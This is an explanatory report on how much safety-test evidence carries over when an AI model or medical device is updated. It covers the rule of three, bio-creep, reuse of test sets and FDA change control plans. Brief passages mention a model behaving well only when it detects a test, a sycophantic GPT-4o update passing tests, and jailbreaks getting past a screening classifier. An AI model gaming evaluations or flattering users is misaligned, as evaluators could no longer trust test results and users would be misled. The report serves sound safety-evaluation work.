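| Safeguards | Greatly: they account for the difference in cyber ability between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Users may see a notice when a safeguard acts, but not a new threshold |
| Tools and scaffold | Greatly if a tool allows new actions; otherwise from very little to about 16 points on coding tests | The business that adds them knows, but the model's developer may not |
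| System prompt | Greatly for behaviour, as with Grok | Outsiders can see it only if the provider publishes the prompt actually in use |
| Memory and learning | Possibly greatly, because small changes add up, though researchers have few long-term measurements | The provider can log it, but it differs between users |
| Reasoning effort | Usually moderately | Users can see it if the product shows the setting |
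| Serving software and number format | Usually slightly, with occasional serious faults | Users mostly see only the symptoms |

For version 4.2, this order suggests testing the code-running tool before the new system prompt. The developer knows about both changes, but it may never find out if a business later connects the assistant to its customer database. That connection would let the assistant leak or delete records it could not reach before.

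## How much old test evidence still counts after an update

The developer of the friendlier assistant has test results for version 4.1 and would rather not repeat every test on version 4.2. Engineers who assess reactor shutdown software and statisticians who assess medical devices have studied the same problem, and have worked out how much confidence an assessor can carry from one version to the next. They have also worked out how updates that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable change.

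### The rule of three

Suppose version 4.1 answered 3,000 different test questions about medicines and never recommended a dangerous dose. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because 3,000 questions might miss a rare failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for complications they have not yet seen. After n cases without a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30. For version 4.1, the upper limit is about 1 dangerous recommendation in 1,000 questions.

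The rule comes from the chance of a clean run. If each answer has a probability p of being dangerous, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the exact limit, which also appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, n is 2,995. A model that gave one dangerous answer in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of passing the test. If the testers saw one dangerous answer, they would need about 4,740 questions in total to support the same limit.

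The trials must be independent, so asking 300 questions ten times each does not count as 3,000 trials. Suppose one question in 500 always gets a dangerous answer. A set of 300 questions has a 55% chance of containing no such question, however many times the testers repeat the set. With 3,000 different questions, the chance is about 0.2%.

Testers usually watch for many kinds of failure at once. If they see none, the 3/n limit applies to all of them combined. But if some kinds occur and the testers then pick out the ones that didn't, they are more likely to pick one that was absent by luck. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that problems like this are common in safety certification and calls for methods that account for the number of possible failures. With 20 kinds of failure, a simple correction roughly doubles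 the number of trials needed, to 6,000.

### Starting again with every update

The strictest policy is to reset the count to zero whenever the model changes. The table shows the burden this places on a developer who releases an update every two weeks.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for each version | Clean trials for 26 updates a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7,774 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 77,870 |
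| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 778,856 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 78 million |

If a person took two minutes to check each answer, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 for every update would take about 2,600 hours a year. Ruling out 1 in 10,000 would take ten times as long.

Some safety standards do not count old evidence after a change. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts past operating experience as evidence only for an identical system used under identical conditions. They think this wastes useful evidence. They argue that a small change can greatly reduce reliability but rarely does, so experience with the old version is still relevant. It is difficult to work out how much less that experience should count.

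### Carrying confidence to the new version

Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that version 4.1 gave dangerous doses less than once in 1,000 answers, and 90% sure that the update did not make this failure more common. If both beliefs are true, version 4.2 also meets the limit. The first has a 5% chance of being false and the second a 10% chance. In the worst case these chances do not overlap, so the assessor can be sure of only

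100% − 5% − 10% = 85%.

This calculation is not especially pessimistic. If the two doubts were independent, the result would be 85.5%.

The doubts add up over a series of updates. If the assessor is 90% sure that each update did no harm, the guaranteed confidence in the original limit falls to 75% after the second update, 5% after the ninth and zero after the tenth. To be at least 90% sure of the original limit after 26 updates, the assessor would have to be about 99.8% sure of each one.

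The assessor needs grounds for these percentages, which are degrees of belief. Answering 3,000 test questions without a failure does not by itself justify 95% confidence, which also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand. For the belief about the update, Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. If a developer had made 26 updates in a year and none had made the system worse, the upper limit for harmful updates, by the formula above, would be 10.9%. That record would support about 90% confidence that the next update is harmless, provided that the developer would have noticed any harm and that the next update resembles the earlier ones. Emergent misalignment is a reason to doubt both conditions, since narrow training can spoil answers on subjects that nobody thought to test.

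### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

The assessor can also test the new version and combine the results with the old evidence. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how to do this for systems such as the software that shuts down a reactor. They use Bayesian inference, in which an assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, then revises these probabilities as test results come in.

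Few assessors can honestly give a probability for every possible pair of failure rates for two systems. Littlewood's team therefore asks only how sure the assessor is that the old system met some limit, and how sure they are that the new one is no worse. Many sets of probabilities fit these two answers. The method uses the set that gives the worst result for the new system, so the result is never more optimistic than the assessor's answers allow.

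The table shows the worst-case expected chance that the new system fails the next time someone needs it. The assessor is 99% sure that the old system failed at most once in 1,000 uses.

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | No tests | 10 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests | 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.1% | 0.51% | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 0.17% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
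| 100% | 1.1% | 0.14% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

In the first row, the assessor's doubts add up to 11%. Before any tests, the worst case is an 11% chance that the system always fails. Ten tests without a failure rule that out, which is why the figure drops so quickly.

But the result never falls below 0.1%, even after unlimited clean tests. The assessor said only that the old system failed at most once in 1,000 uses and that the new one is no worse, so both might fail exactly that often. To go lower, the assessor has to say more about how good the old system might be. If there were also a 50% chance that the old system had no faults, 10,000 clean tests would reduce the figure in the first row to 0.0037%. An engineer might be able to defend such a claim for a simple shutdown program, but nobody could for a chat assistant.

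Evidence from the old system does not always reduce the testing needed after a change. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor knows the old system in detail and is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In that case, 100,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate of about 1 in 9,000. A standard formula that ignores the old system requires about 40,000 tests for the same rate. If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, 100,000 tests support a rate of about 1 in 38,000, while the standard formula requires 175,000. The comparison is rough because the two methods measure slightly different things, but it suggests that carrying evidence over is worthwhile mainly when the assessor has very little doubt about the change.

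Littlewood and colleagues also warn against starting with the old system's probabilities and updating them with the new test results, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. The result is too optimistic because the new version may have repaired the worst faults only partly, leaving a system that fails too often but still passes most tests. A clean run is then weaker evidence than it would have been for the old system, whose worst faults would have shown up quickly. In one example, after 100,000 clean tests, this method gives an expected failure rate about a third of the worst-case figure.

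All these results assume that tests are independent and represent real use, that no test fails, and that the new system does the same job in the same surroundings. The friendlier assistant does not fully meet the condition about the job because it has a new code tool.

In a follow-up paper, Salako and colleagues found that more old evidence can eventually make the worst case worse. Using figures for a self-driving car, they asked how many miles without a death would give 95% confidence in a rate below one death per 100 million miles. A car with no predecessor would need about 75.5 million miles. Experience with an older version could reduce that distance, but once the old version had driven more than several hundred million miles without a death, the distance required for the new one began to rise, eventually without limit. This happened because the assessor's statements did not rule out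 a new version that narrowly missed the target whenever the old one was superb. Salako's team expects readers to find this absurd, and advises assessors who get such a result to look for relevant knowledge they have left out.

### Comparing two versions on the same requests

Developers more often run a regression test, in which they give both versions the same requests and check whether anything has got worse. The result of a small test is easy to misread. If refusals fell from 98 in 100 to 92 in 100, the difference would not be statistically significant by a standard test. A developer who approved every update without a significant decline would approve this one, and with a smaller test, even larger declines could pass.

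A non-inferiority test requires the developer to show that an update is not worse than the old version by more than a chosen margin, such as one percentage point. If the data don't rule out a larger decline, the developer doesn't approve the update, so a small test blocks good updates instead of letting bad ones through. If both versions really refused 98% of requests, the developer would need to test each version on about 2,400 requests to have an 80% chance of approving the update, with a 5% risk of approving one that was a point worse.

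Chance differences between answers complicate comparisons of test results before and after an update. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on each request 20 times, with different random seeds and temperatures. A single answer matched the majority result for its request 92.5% of the time, and using three answers raised this to 95%. Two single-answer runs of this unchanged model could therefore disagree on roughly 75 to 140 requests in 1,000, and a developer might mistake these disagreements for effects of an update.

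Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose tracking how often the type of outcome changes between versions, such as from a refusal to an answer. A change may be an improvement, so the measure is mainly useful for finding requests that someone should inspect. It also misses changes within a type. If both versions answer a medical question but only the second gives a dangerous dose, the measure stays the same.

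### Bio-creep

Even a good non-inferiority test can fail when a developer uses it repeatedly. Suppose each of ten updates makes the assistant friendlier but lowers its refusal rate by 0.8 percentage points. If the margin is one point and the tests are large enough to measure the drop accurately, each update passes when compared with the version before it, but the refusal rate falls by eight points in total.

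| Version | Refusal rate | Loss since the previous version | Loss since the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | – | – |
| After update 1 | 97.2% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| After update 2 | 96.4% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| After update 5 | 94.0% | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| After update 10 | 90.0% | 0.8 | 8.0 |

If the developer compares each version with the one before, all ten updates pass, but the final version fails to refuse five times as many dangerous requests as the original. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, when a series of drugs that are each "not much worse" than the last can end up much worse than the first. The second update fails if the developer compares every version with the original instead.

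Comparing only with the original, on the other hand, can let a later update undo an earlier improvement. If an early update had raised the refusal rate to 99.5%, a later one could lower it to 97% and still pass.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated both methods in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The FDA was then considering an early form of the PCCP, and the researchers wanted to know what would happen if a fixed rule approved updates automatically. The simulated model diagnoses a disease. Its sensitivity is the share of sick people it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than five percentage points and at least one improves.

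They also designed two policies that limit errors. Both compare a proposed model with every model approved so far, starting with the oldest. The first, BAC, limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over the most recent rounds (15 in the simulations). Each new set of tests uses up part of this allowance until the tests are old enough to drop out of the count. A developer who proposes many updates therefore has to meet a stricter standard for each.

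The second policy, BABR, adds to the budget when a model proves better than the previous best. It allows occasional bad approvals if there are enough real improvements.

Feng's team ran each simulation 50 times. The first was designed to cause bio-creep. The developer submitted up to 200 proposals, each 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, and alternated which one got worse. In the second, proposals improved for 15 rounds, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. In the third, an honest developer retrained the same model on a growing set of patients. The table gives sensitivity; the results for specificity were similar in the first two simulations.

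| Policy | Slow decline: final model | Ups and downs: final model | Growing data: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with the latest | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Approve everything | Becomes useless | 71.1% | 92.2% |

Comparing with the latest model lost about seven points in the first simulation, and comparing with the original did badly in the second. BAC and BABR did well in both but were too cautious in the third, where nearly every update was an improvement. Approving everything there would have given patients a model almost ten points more sensitive on average, but a developer does not know in advance which situation it is in.

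Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies cannot control errors indefinitely without rejecting many good updates. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between. For the assistant, the experts could use this review to check the current version against the original safety evaluation.

### Using the same test again and again

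A test set also becomes less informative as a developer reuses it. Suppose the developer trains 20 candidate versions, each with a true refusal rate of 98% on dangerous requests, tests them all on the same 1,000 requests, and releases the one with the best score. On average, a candidate will fail to refuse 20 requests. But if the candidates' mistakes are independent, the best-scoring one will fail to refuse only about 12, so the developer will report a refusal rate of 98.8%. The released version will still refuse only about 98% of new dangerous requests.

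The problem gets worse if engineers look at the failures and train the next version to fix them. The model may learn to refuse those particular requests without refusing others like them, and its score will rise anyway.

The simplest remedy is to use new requests for each decision. BAC and BABR do this by testing only on data that arrives after the developer has proposed the model. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on both a permanent set and a new set that reflects changes in use. The permanent set is good for checking whether an old fault has returned, but the developer should estimate the failure rate from the new set.

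When new data is expensive, the developer can restrict what it learns from each test. Feng's team cites two methods from machine learning research. The reusable holdout keeps a test set hidden and gives the developer the score on the training data unless the two scores differ noticeably, in which case it gives the test score with random noise added. The Ladder, designed for competitions, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set amount. Both methods make it harder to tune a model to the quirks of the test. Neither would help much with the assistant's new code tool, because the old test set contains no tasks for it.

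### When the users change

BAC and BABR assume that the people using a model stay much the same. In one simulation by Feng's team, the users changed in a way that made inferior models look better at certain times. BAC approved some of these models and ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the original model would have reached 77.3%.

A later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), presents a method that adjusts how readily it approves updates. After each round, it uses new patient data to identify which approval strategies would have done well and gives those more influence. When performance often drops, it approves updates less readily. It can also withhold a prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty.

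Because the method can withhold predictions, it can guarantee a limit on the average penalty over the whole period, however bad the proposed updates are. If a completely wrong prediction has a penalty of 1, withholding one has a penalty of 0.10, and the chosen margin is 0.02, the average stays at or below 0.12. The guarantee requires a limit on how much the population can change from one round to the next, and correct answers for a sample of patients in every round. It covers only the average, so some rounds can be worse.

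A chat assistant could withhold an answer by refusing or by passing the conversation to a person. But its developer seldom finds out whether a user followed the assistant's advice and came to harm, whereas a hospital eventually learns whether most patients had the disease.

### Where these methods stop for general-purpose models

A medical device has a stated purpose and a known group of patients, so testers can choose cases that resemble real use. There is no agreed description of how people use a general-purpose assistant. Suppose version 4.2 gives dangerous advice once in every 50 emotional conversations and never in other conversations. If 1% of the test conversations are emotional, the failure rate in the test is 1 in 5,000, and a test of 3,000 conversations will more likely than not show no failures. If 10% of real conversations are emotional, the failure rate in use is 1 in 500. The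 update itself could cause this mismatch, because people may confide more in a friendlier assistant.

Rare but severe failures are hard to rule out even with a perfect sample. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test should shift an evaluator's odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. For a rate of 1 in 100, 138 clean prompts are enough to double the odds in favour of the lower rate. With 100,000 clean prompts, the odds double only for rates of about 1.4 in 100,000 or higher. At a rate just below that, a service handling 100 million requests a day could produce more than 1,000 failures daily.

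Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In an illustration by Kaur, a testing campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One campaign that fails to break the model is as informative as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harm in a test for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But the evaluator must know both percentages. If a campaign breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure provides no evidence. To estimate the difference, evaluators need models they already know to be safe or unsafe.

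A model that recognises tests would also undermine the calculations. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant behaves well only because it can tell it is being tested. Three thousand clean answers would not reduce this doubt, since such a model would give clean answers every time. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy when it detects a test, more prompts or different methods mostly measure that strategy again.

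The methods are better suited to parts of the deployed stack that have a narrow job, such as a classifier that screens requests for help with cyberattacks. The developer can sample requests from real traffic, have people label them, and compare each new classifier with every approved one. Attackers would still make this difficult, because they change their requests when they find a way past the classifier. Feng's guarantee holds if the population reacts to the model, but only up to a fixed limit per round, and a new jailbreak could spread fast enough to exceed that limit.

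## Approving changes in advance under the FDA's change control plans

Like many medical devices, a classifier that screens requests for help with cyberattacks has one job, and people can count its mistakes. The FDA can approve some future changes to such a device when it approves the device itself. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists the changes and the tests each one must pass.

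### Why makers seldom retrained approved devices

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways*, 1,553 of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices in September 2026 were 510(k) clearances. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence. A third route, De Novo, is for new types of device with lower risk.

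A device maker generally has to file a new 510(k) or a supplement to the premarket approval for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model can be such a change. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and the software that looks for tumours misses more of them in the new images. The maker could retrain the model on images from that scanner, but the hospital would have to keep using the old version until the FDA had reviewed the retrained one.

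In *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) describe re-approval as slow and extremely expensive, especially for small companies, and argue that it kept obsolete models in use for too long. They also point to obstacles unrelated to approval, such as privacy laws that can prevent a maker from keeping the patient data it would need to retrain a model from scratch.

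Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, searched FDA documents up to July 2023 and found 416 different AI devices. They counted an update each time a maker obtained a new authorisation by comparing a device with one of the maker's own earlier AI devices of the same type. By this measure, 101 devices had at least one update, but makers reported retraining only six on new data. The most common update, in 55 devices, was a new prediction task. FractureDetect, for example, first detected broken wrists and later also covered ankles, elbows and other parts of the body.

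These figures don't show that regulation was the main obstacle. Makers also had to file a new submission to add a prediction task, and many did. Wu and colleagues think that makers had a stronger economic incentive to market new features than to improve an existing model. The number of retrained devices may also be higher, because the makers of 22 devices reported changes to the model without explaining them, and the study could not count changes that needed no new authorisation.

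### From a discussion paper to law

The FDA proposed change control plans for AI devices in a discussion paper in April 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes them as a response to the need for follow-on submissions. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a maker doesn't need a supplement or a new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared.

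The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024. It reissued the guidance in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarizes the reissue and describes the same three-part plan and the same kinds of example. A later review, *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, still treats the August 2025 version as the final guidance.

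In 2026 the FDA planned to finalise separate guidance on change control plans for all medical devices, according to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. That August the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) to help other countries adopt the plans for medical software. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, reports that the document limits changes to those within the software's original intended use.

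A PCCP gives a device maker less freedom than 10 CFR 50.59 gives a reactor operator. The operator may make any change that passes a test of eight general questions, while the device maker may use the plan only for changes already described to the FDA. In return, the device maker knows in advance what evidence each change needs.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or the software itself will make the update, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

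Suitable changes include retraining to make a model more accurate, accepting images from more types of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients already within the device's approved use. A plan can sometimes allow a simple new input, such as the patient's age.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will carry out and test each change. It has four components:

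- **Data:** where new cases will come from, how doctors will establish the correct diagnosis, and how the maker will keep test cases away from the people developing the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what will prompt retraining, such as a certain number of new cases or a decline in accuracy.
- **Evaluation:** the measurements, the statistical tests and the results that the new version must achieve.
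- **Update procedures:** how the maker will install the new version, tell users about it and monitor it afterwards.

The evaluation covers the whole device as well as the part the maker meant to improve. The FDA expects makers to compare a new version with both the original device and the latest version, which guards against bio-creep.

The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change and how the tests address those risks. It must also cover how one change affects another and the combined effect of all the changes. For example, a plan might include retraining a model for children and accepting images from a cheaper scanner. The model could pass the tests for each change and still do badly on children's images from the cheaper scanner.

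The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. It does not intend to re-review changes the maker has made under an authorised plan, even if the maker later files a submission for something else. The maker must produce the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the agency and keep it in its own quality system (its procedures for design, testing and records). The FDA can therefore refuse a plan in some cases if the maker has a poor record of following those procedures.

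### What a plan cannot cover

A plan cannot change a device's intended use, and the FDA thinks it generally should not change which patients and conditions the device is approved for. The agency uses hypothetical devices to show where these limits fall.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for intensive care patients | Fewer false alarms, with about the same share of emergencies detected | Predicting an emergency before it begins |
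| Software that analyses skin lesions | Two more smartphones with good enough cameras | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients instead of doctors |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients named in the plan | The same retraining, tested against a different standard for the right answer |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | More misplaced tubes detected, and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

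Some of the changes outside the plans look like improvements. The intensive care model began predicting emergencies without losing accuracy at its original task, and the collapsed-lung detector was as accurate as the feeding-tube detector. But the plans contained no methods for testing these new functions. FractureDetect's expansion from wrists to ankles would probably have needed a new submission for the same reason. PCCPs make retraining easier but help little with adding new functions, the type of change Wu and colleagues found most often.

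### The intensive care alarm with numbers

The FDA uses letters in place of numbers for the intensive care alarm, so the figures here are invented. The maker wants to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. Its plan requires a statistically significant drop in false alarms, and the share of emergencies detected can be no more than 3 percentage points below the original device's.

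The maker retrains the model and runs both versions on new recordings that contain 1,000 emergencies.

| Measure | Original | Retrained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 500 patient-days | 2,000 | 1,500 | A 25% fall, which is significant |
| Emergencies detected | 900 of 1,000 | 893 of 1,000 | A fall of 0.7 points |

The maker still has to show that chance isn't hiding a fall much larger than the measured 0.7 points. The original model detected 40 emergencies that the retrained model missed, and the retrained model detected 33 that the original missed. A standard calculation from these disagreements gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 1.0. The whole interval is within the 3-point margin, so the maker can release the new version without asking the FDA. With only 200 emergencies and the same rate of disagreement, the interval would have extended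 to a fall of 4.4 points, and the update would have failed.

The plan sets the margin relative to the original device. If a second update detected 880 emergencies and disagreed with the earlier versions about as often, it would fail because of its 2-point drop from the original. It would just pass if the margin were measured from the first update, because that drop would be 1.3 points.

### When a retrained model misses its criteria

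The plan must state that if a new version has an "unresolvable failure" in testing, the maker will record the failure and not release that change. The maker may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a technician loading the wrong recordings. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the FDA added this distinction between resolvable and unresolvable failures in the final version.

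The distinction is reasonable, but a maker could abuse it. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, it has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. The records therefore need to show every failed attempt and the reason for repeating the test.

A maker that can't follow the plan can keep the old version or file a new submission. If it releases the change anyway, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain an injunction. The maker can't loosen the plan's criteria after seeing the results, because changing the plan generally requires a new authorisation.

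### How users find out

The FDA recommends that makers use a device's labelling to tell users that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the supporting data and the device's current performance. It should not describe changes the maker hasn't made yet, since a doctor might think the device could already do something it can't.

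The FDA also recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests and the results each change must achieve, though makers can leave out trade secrets. Even so, a doctor could learn more about a future update to such a device than most customers can about a past update to a chat assistant.

### Plans in practice

Few AI devices have an authorised change control plan. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) reports plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The share may have risen during that period. IntuitionLabs, a vendor, puts it at 10.2% of new AI clearances in 2025, but its page repeats another company's count.

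*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the public record included a list of changes for 90% of the 43 plans, a protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Makers with a notification plan mostly used labelling or instructions, while 33% used messages in the device's interface and 30% contacted users directly. The FDA may have seen items that are missing from the public record, but outsiders can't check a plan without them.

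Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and think makers face barriers that nobody has yet identified. One likely explanation, from the IMDRF document, is that a plan complicates the first submission for both the maker and the regulator. A maker has to do the extra work before it knows whether it will want to make the changes. Other countries may also treat the same plan differently.

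Fibresolve is a rare example of software with detailed published results for an update made under a change control plan. It reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it together with its plan in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity is missing, the software uses the first version instead.

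The developers tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The first version detected the disease in 34 of those 83 patients, and the second in 37. Of the 217 patients without the disease, the first version was right about 188 and the second about 191. The plan allowed the share of correct results in either group to fall by up to 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the change among patients with the disease ran from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 9.1, so the update passed easily.

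This is good evidence that the update did no great harm but weak evidence that it helped, because the versions gave the same answer for almost 97% of patients. The 10-point margin was also generous. The first version detected only 41% of patients with the disease, so a loss of that size would have meant missing about a quarter of those it used to find. The developers kept the test patients out of the training data but had already tested the first version on them. The results would become less informative with each further update tested on the same group.

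### The debate over locked algorithms

A locked algorithm stays the same after approval, while an adaptive one keeps learning from new patients. In 2019 Babic and co-authors argued that regulators were wrong to focus on locking algorithms or planning their future changes, and should monitor risk continuously instead. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, call the choice between locked and adaptive systems "the update problem".

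The best argument for Babic's position is that a locked model can become unsafe without changing, because patients, scanners and medical practice change around it. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with models that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays from three US hospitals. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model scores a random X-ray with a collapsed lung higher than a random one without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained at the first hospital reached about 0.84 there but only 0.65 at the second, a drop that a regulator who had locked the model and stopped monitoring it would have missed.

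But the same experiment shows why regulators might hesitate to let models adapt freely. After the team retrained that model on 5,000 X-rays from the second hospital, its score there rose from 0.65 to 0.88, while its score at the first hospital fell from 0.84 to 0.69. Across all pairs of hospitals, retraining on average raised the score by 0.075 at the new hospital and lowered it by 0.176 at the original one. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier while learning something new.

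Forgetting may be partly avoidable. Wu's team simply continued training on the new X-rays, but González and colleagues report that mixing in some of the earlier examples has helped other models keep what they had learned. This works only if the maker has kept the earlier images, which privacy rules may prevent. Tests under a PCCP could also detect forgetting if they included patients from the first hospital.

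An adaptive model can also learn something dangerous after approval. Hatherley and Sparrow cite a model that learned to classify pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because of a misleading pattern in its training data. A locked model with this fault would already have it during the approval tests, when someone might notice. An attacker who fed false data to an adaptive model could also affect every later patient instead of a single result.

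If each hospital's copy learns from its own patients, the copies also become different from one another, and someone has to monitor each one. Suppose 200 hospitals each have a copy, and each copy independently has a 1% chance of going badly wrong. The chance that at least one does is about 87%. Makers can avoid this by training one shared model on data from every hospital, but that model might work less well for a hospital with unusual patients than one that learned from those patients alone.

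Under the final guidance, makers can propose local versions and automatic updates, though the FDA treats automatic updates as more complex and suggests limiting how far they can go. The practical debate is then mostly about monitoring. According to Hatherley and Sparrow, critics of the early proposals objected that the FDA had hardly explained how anyone would monitor these devices and might leave the monitoring to the makers.

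The agency has moved some way towards the critics. In an FDA presentation, *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, Paulsen (2024) quotes agency leaders who had come to favour monitoring AI where it is used. In its final guidance, the agency expects makers to monitor their devices as they update them, and includes questions about tracking harm after each update and returning to an earlier version. But the makers still do the monitoring, and if they look only for the errors they expected when they wrote the plan, they could miss others.

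González and colleagues also object that the FDA does not define what counts as an improvement or a deterioration. A new version might, for example, detect more disease in men and less in women. The agency leaves that definition to each plan, which makes sense because the harm from a missed cancer or a false alarm varies by device. The researchers also want makers to settle such trade-offs before approval. The quality of the arrangement therefore depends on how carefully the FDA reviews the margins and patient groups in each plan, as Fibresolve's 10-point margin illustrates.

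### Trying a plan on a general-purpose model

PCCPs work best when a device has one intended use, testers can measure its performance, and changes have limited effects. The friendlier assistant fits all three conditions poorly.

The FDA's examples rely heavily on a device's intended use to determine which changes a plan can cover. Software that looks for feeding tubes would clearly gain a new function if it also detected collapsed lungs. But if an AI assistant's intended use is to help people with whatever they ask, almost nothing is outside it, and a developer could describe even the ability to run code as a better way of helping. If the developer listed every permitted use instead, the list would be very long and users would soon go beyond it.

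A change control plan protects only what its tests measure. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did well in the company's tests, so it could have met the requirements of a plan based on them.

The effects of changing an AI assistant are also harder to limit. A retrained tumour detector still produces a tumour score, so the main danger is that it makes more of the mistakes testers already know about, whereas a fine-tuned assistant can write anything and so can start making new kinds of mistakes. The table sorts common updates by how well a plan would suit them.

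| Update | Would a plan suit it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a classifier that screens for cyberattack requests | Yes | It still only allows or blocks a request, and testers can count both kinds of mistake |
| Running the same weights on new hardware or at lower precision | Mostly | The aim is to keep the same behaviour, so testers can compare answers to the same requests |
| Adding new documents to an existing search tool | Mostly, if the plan names the sources | The developer can check the documents, but one could still contain harmful instructions |
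| Rewording the system prompt | Only for narrow changes | The developer can specify the wording, but a single line can affect many conversations |
| Fine-tuning for a friendlier tone | No, or only as one part of a wider review | The training can alter behaviour that nobody measured |
| Adding a tool that runs code | No | It gives the assistant a new function |
| Switching to a newly trained model | No | All of its behaviour may change |

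For the classifier, the developer could copy the FDA's three parts almost directly. The description would permit monthly retraining on newly labelled requests, provided the categories of forbidden content stayed the same. Under the protocol, people who had not worked on the classifier would label 5,000 new dangerous requests and 20,000 harmless ones. A new version's detection rate for dangerous requests could be no more than one percentage point below that of either the original or the latest version, and it could block no more than 0.5% of harmless requests. The impact assessment would cover risks such as blocking legitimate security researchers.

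Unlike tumours, attackers look for ways past a classifier, and if one succeeds, the developer can't wait until the end of the month to respond. The plan could authorise the developer to make the classifier stricter at once, within a stated range, and to run the full tests afterwards. The stricter classifier would block some harmless requests in the meantime. The developer would have to run the full tests before loosening it again.

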